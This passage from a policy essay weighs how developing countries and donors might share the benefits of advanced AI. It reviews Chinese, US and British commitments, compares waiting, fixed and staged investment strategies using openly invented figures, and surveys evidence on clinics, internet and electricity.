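China has made some of the most concrete promises. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These figures come from *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. If the places were divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN,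 each country would get about seven a year.

MAZU is a good example of a narrow system that is useful and hard to misuse. But China's largest contribution may be open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its government didn't plan as aid. The hypothetical country could use these models as its reserve.

The United States mostly sells its AI to other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages that combine American chips, models and applications, with help from government lenders. A subsidised loan for such a package would count as benefit sharing. The packages could eventually supply AI workers, if the buyer could afford the running costs. In September 2024 the State Department and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced a partnership that committed more than $100 million to AI access, training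 and local data. In February 2026 the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, announced a Tech Corps to help partner countries use American AI.

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a Manchester Compact on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong
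- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The compact responds directly to the prospect of AI that improves itself. It could make automated research safer, but the announcement offers poorer countries no research time and no share of the discoveries. It does offer other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. That could help a government decide whether a foreign model is safe to use in its clinics. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board. Britain could make the compact more attractive to other countries by adding a benefit, such as a small quota of automated research time for malaria and crop diseases.

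None of the commitments in the table includes machine research time, or enough inference compute to run AI workers across a whole country. The Pandemic Agreement would cover cures, but only in an emergency. These gaps are understandable while the capabilities don't fully exist, but they would become serious if AI workers arrived in 2029 and governments took as long to agree on a new scheme as the UN has taken with its fund.

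### Waiting, building once or building in stages

A country or donor can respond to uncertain dates in three ways. It can wait until a capability arrives, build a complete scheme for the capability it expects, or build in stages and decide on later stages when it knows more. A simple calculation for the hypothetical country, from 2027 to 2046, shows how these strategies differ. It uses these invented values:

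- Power, internet, digital records and better clinics ("the basics") cost $500 million and take five years to build. They are then worth $100 million a year without any advanced AI.
- AI workers are worth another $200 million a year, after paying for compute, if the country has the basics. Without them, AI workers are worth $40 million a year, because only the cities can use them.
- Chips bought in 2027 cost $400 million and last six years. They save $50 million in rent in each of those years in which good AI workers exist.

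The country that waits starts building the basics only when AI workers arrive. Under the fixed scheme, a country builds the basics and buys the chips in 2027. Under the staged plan, a country also starts on the basics in 2027, but rents compute only once AI workers are good enough. The table shows the total gain minus the cost of the basics and the chips.

| Strategy | AI workers arrive in 2029 | AI workers arrive in 2037 | AI workers never arrive |
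|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $0 |
| **Fixed scheme** | $3.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| **Stages** | $4.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

Waiting does worst in every case. It falls furthest behind when AI workers arrive late, because the country spends ten years without power lines and clinics it could have been using. The fixed scheme does much better because it also builds this basic infrastructure, but it wastes money on chips. If AI workers arrive in 2037, the chips will already have been obsolete for four years.

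The staged plan comes out ahead partly because of the numbers chosen. If the basics were worth less than $33 million a year by themselves, building them would lose money unless AI workers arrived. The calculation also ignores interest. At 10% interest, the staged plan would still come out ahead if AI workers never arrived, but by less than $0.1 billion.

Buying chips early could also turn out to be right. If AI workers arrive in 2029 but a shortage or an export ban prevents the country from renting any compute until 2033, the staged plan earns $3.8 billion, slightly less than the fixed scheme. A country that expects to be the last to get compute has a reason to buy some chips or, more cheaply, to pay now for the right to rent them later.

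Politics is a bigger risk for the staged plan. Donors may pay for the first stage and lose interest before the second, especially if a recession or an election comes between them. The agreement should therefore name the trigger for the second stage and the minimum sum that follows. It can leave open what the money buys, because cures might arrive before AI workers do, in which case the country would spend the money on drugs and health workers.

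The UN's report describes two funding methods that would suit such a plan. The first is to tie payments to targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. A donor could then release money for digital records once the clinics had working power. The second is vaccine bonds. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the bonds' first five years. Similar bonds could pay for power lines in 2027 that would otherwise wait for the aid budgets of 2035.

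### Which basics are worth building first

Removing the obstacles other than lack of access would probably take substantial resources, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned. The next table divides the $500 million among four kinds of basics.

| Step | Cost | Use without advanced AI | Extra use if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power for clinics, cold stores and small factories** | $250 million | Keeps vaccines cold and machines running | Runs phones, robots and laboratory equipment |
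| **Internet connections** | $100 million | Carries payments, lessons and market prices | Gives people access to rented AI workers |
| **Digital records** | $50 million | Shows which clinics are short of drugs | Gives AI workers the information they need |
| **Better clinics and trained health workers** | $100 million | Treats malaria with existing drugs | Delivers new cures |

The case for clinics is strong. Nearly a billion people in poorer countries rely on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none, according to a 2023 report by the WHO, the World Bank and other agencies. Health workers can save lives with existing medicines. In one randomised trial in Uganda, Martina Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues found that health workers who visited homes and sold cheap medicines reduced deaths among children under five by 27%.

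Internet connections have a good record too. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied the arrival of fast internet cables in 12 African countries and found that employment rose by about 3% to 13%, depending on the data set. People with little schooling also gained jobs.

The evidence on electricity is mixed. In South Africa, Taryn Dinkelman found that bringing power to rural areas raised women's employment by around nine percentage points. But when Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram connected randomly chosen rural homes in Kenya to the grid, they found little effect on the families' incomes, health or children's test scores. The families were also willing to pay far less than the connections cost. Many could afford a few light bulbs and a phone charger but not the appliances that would have earned them money.

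The Kenyan families might have gained more if the power had come with a cheap AI adviser or a machine they could rent, but a donor shouldn't count on that. The hypothetical country should connect clinics, cold stores and workshops before remote homes, which could get small solar panels in the meantime. It should also set aside money for repairs, because a clinic whose battery fails in 2031 will be no better able to use a new cure than one that never had power.
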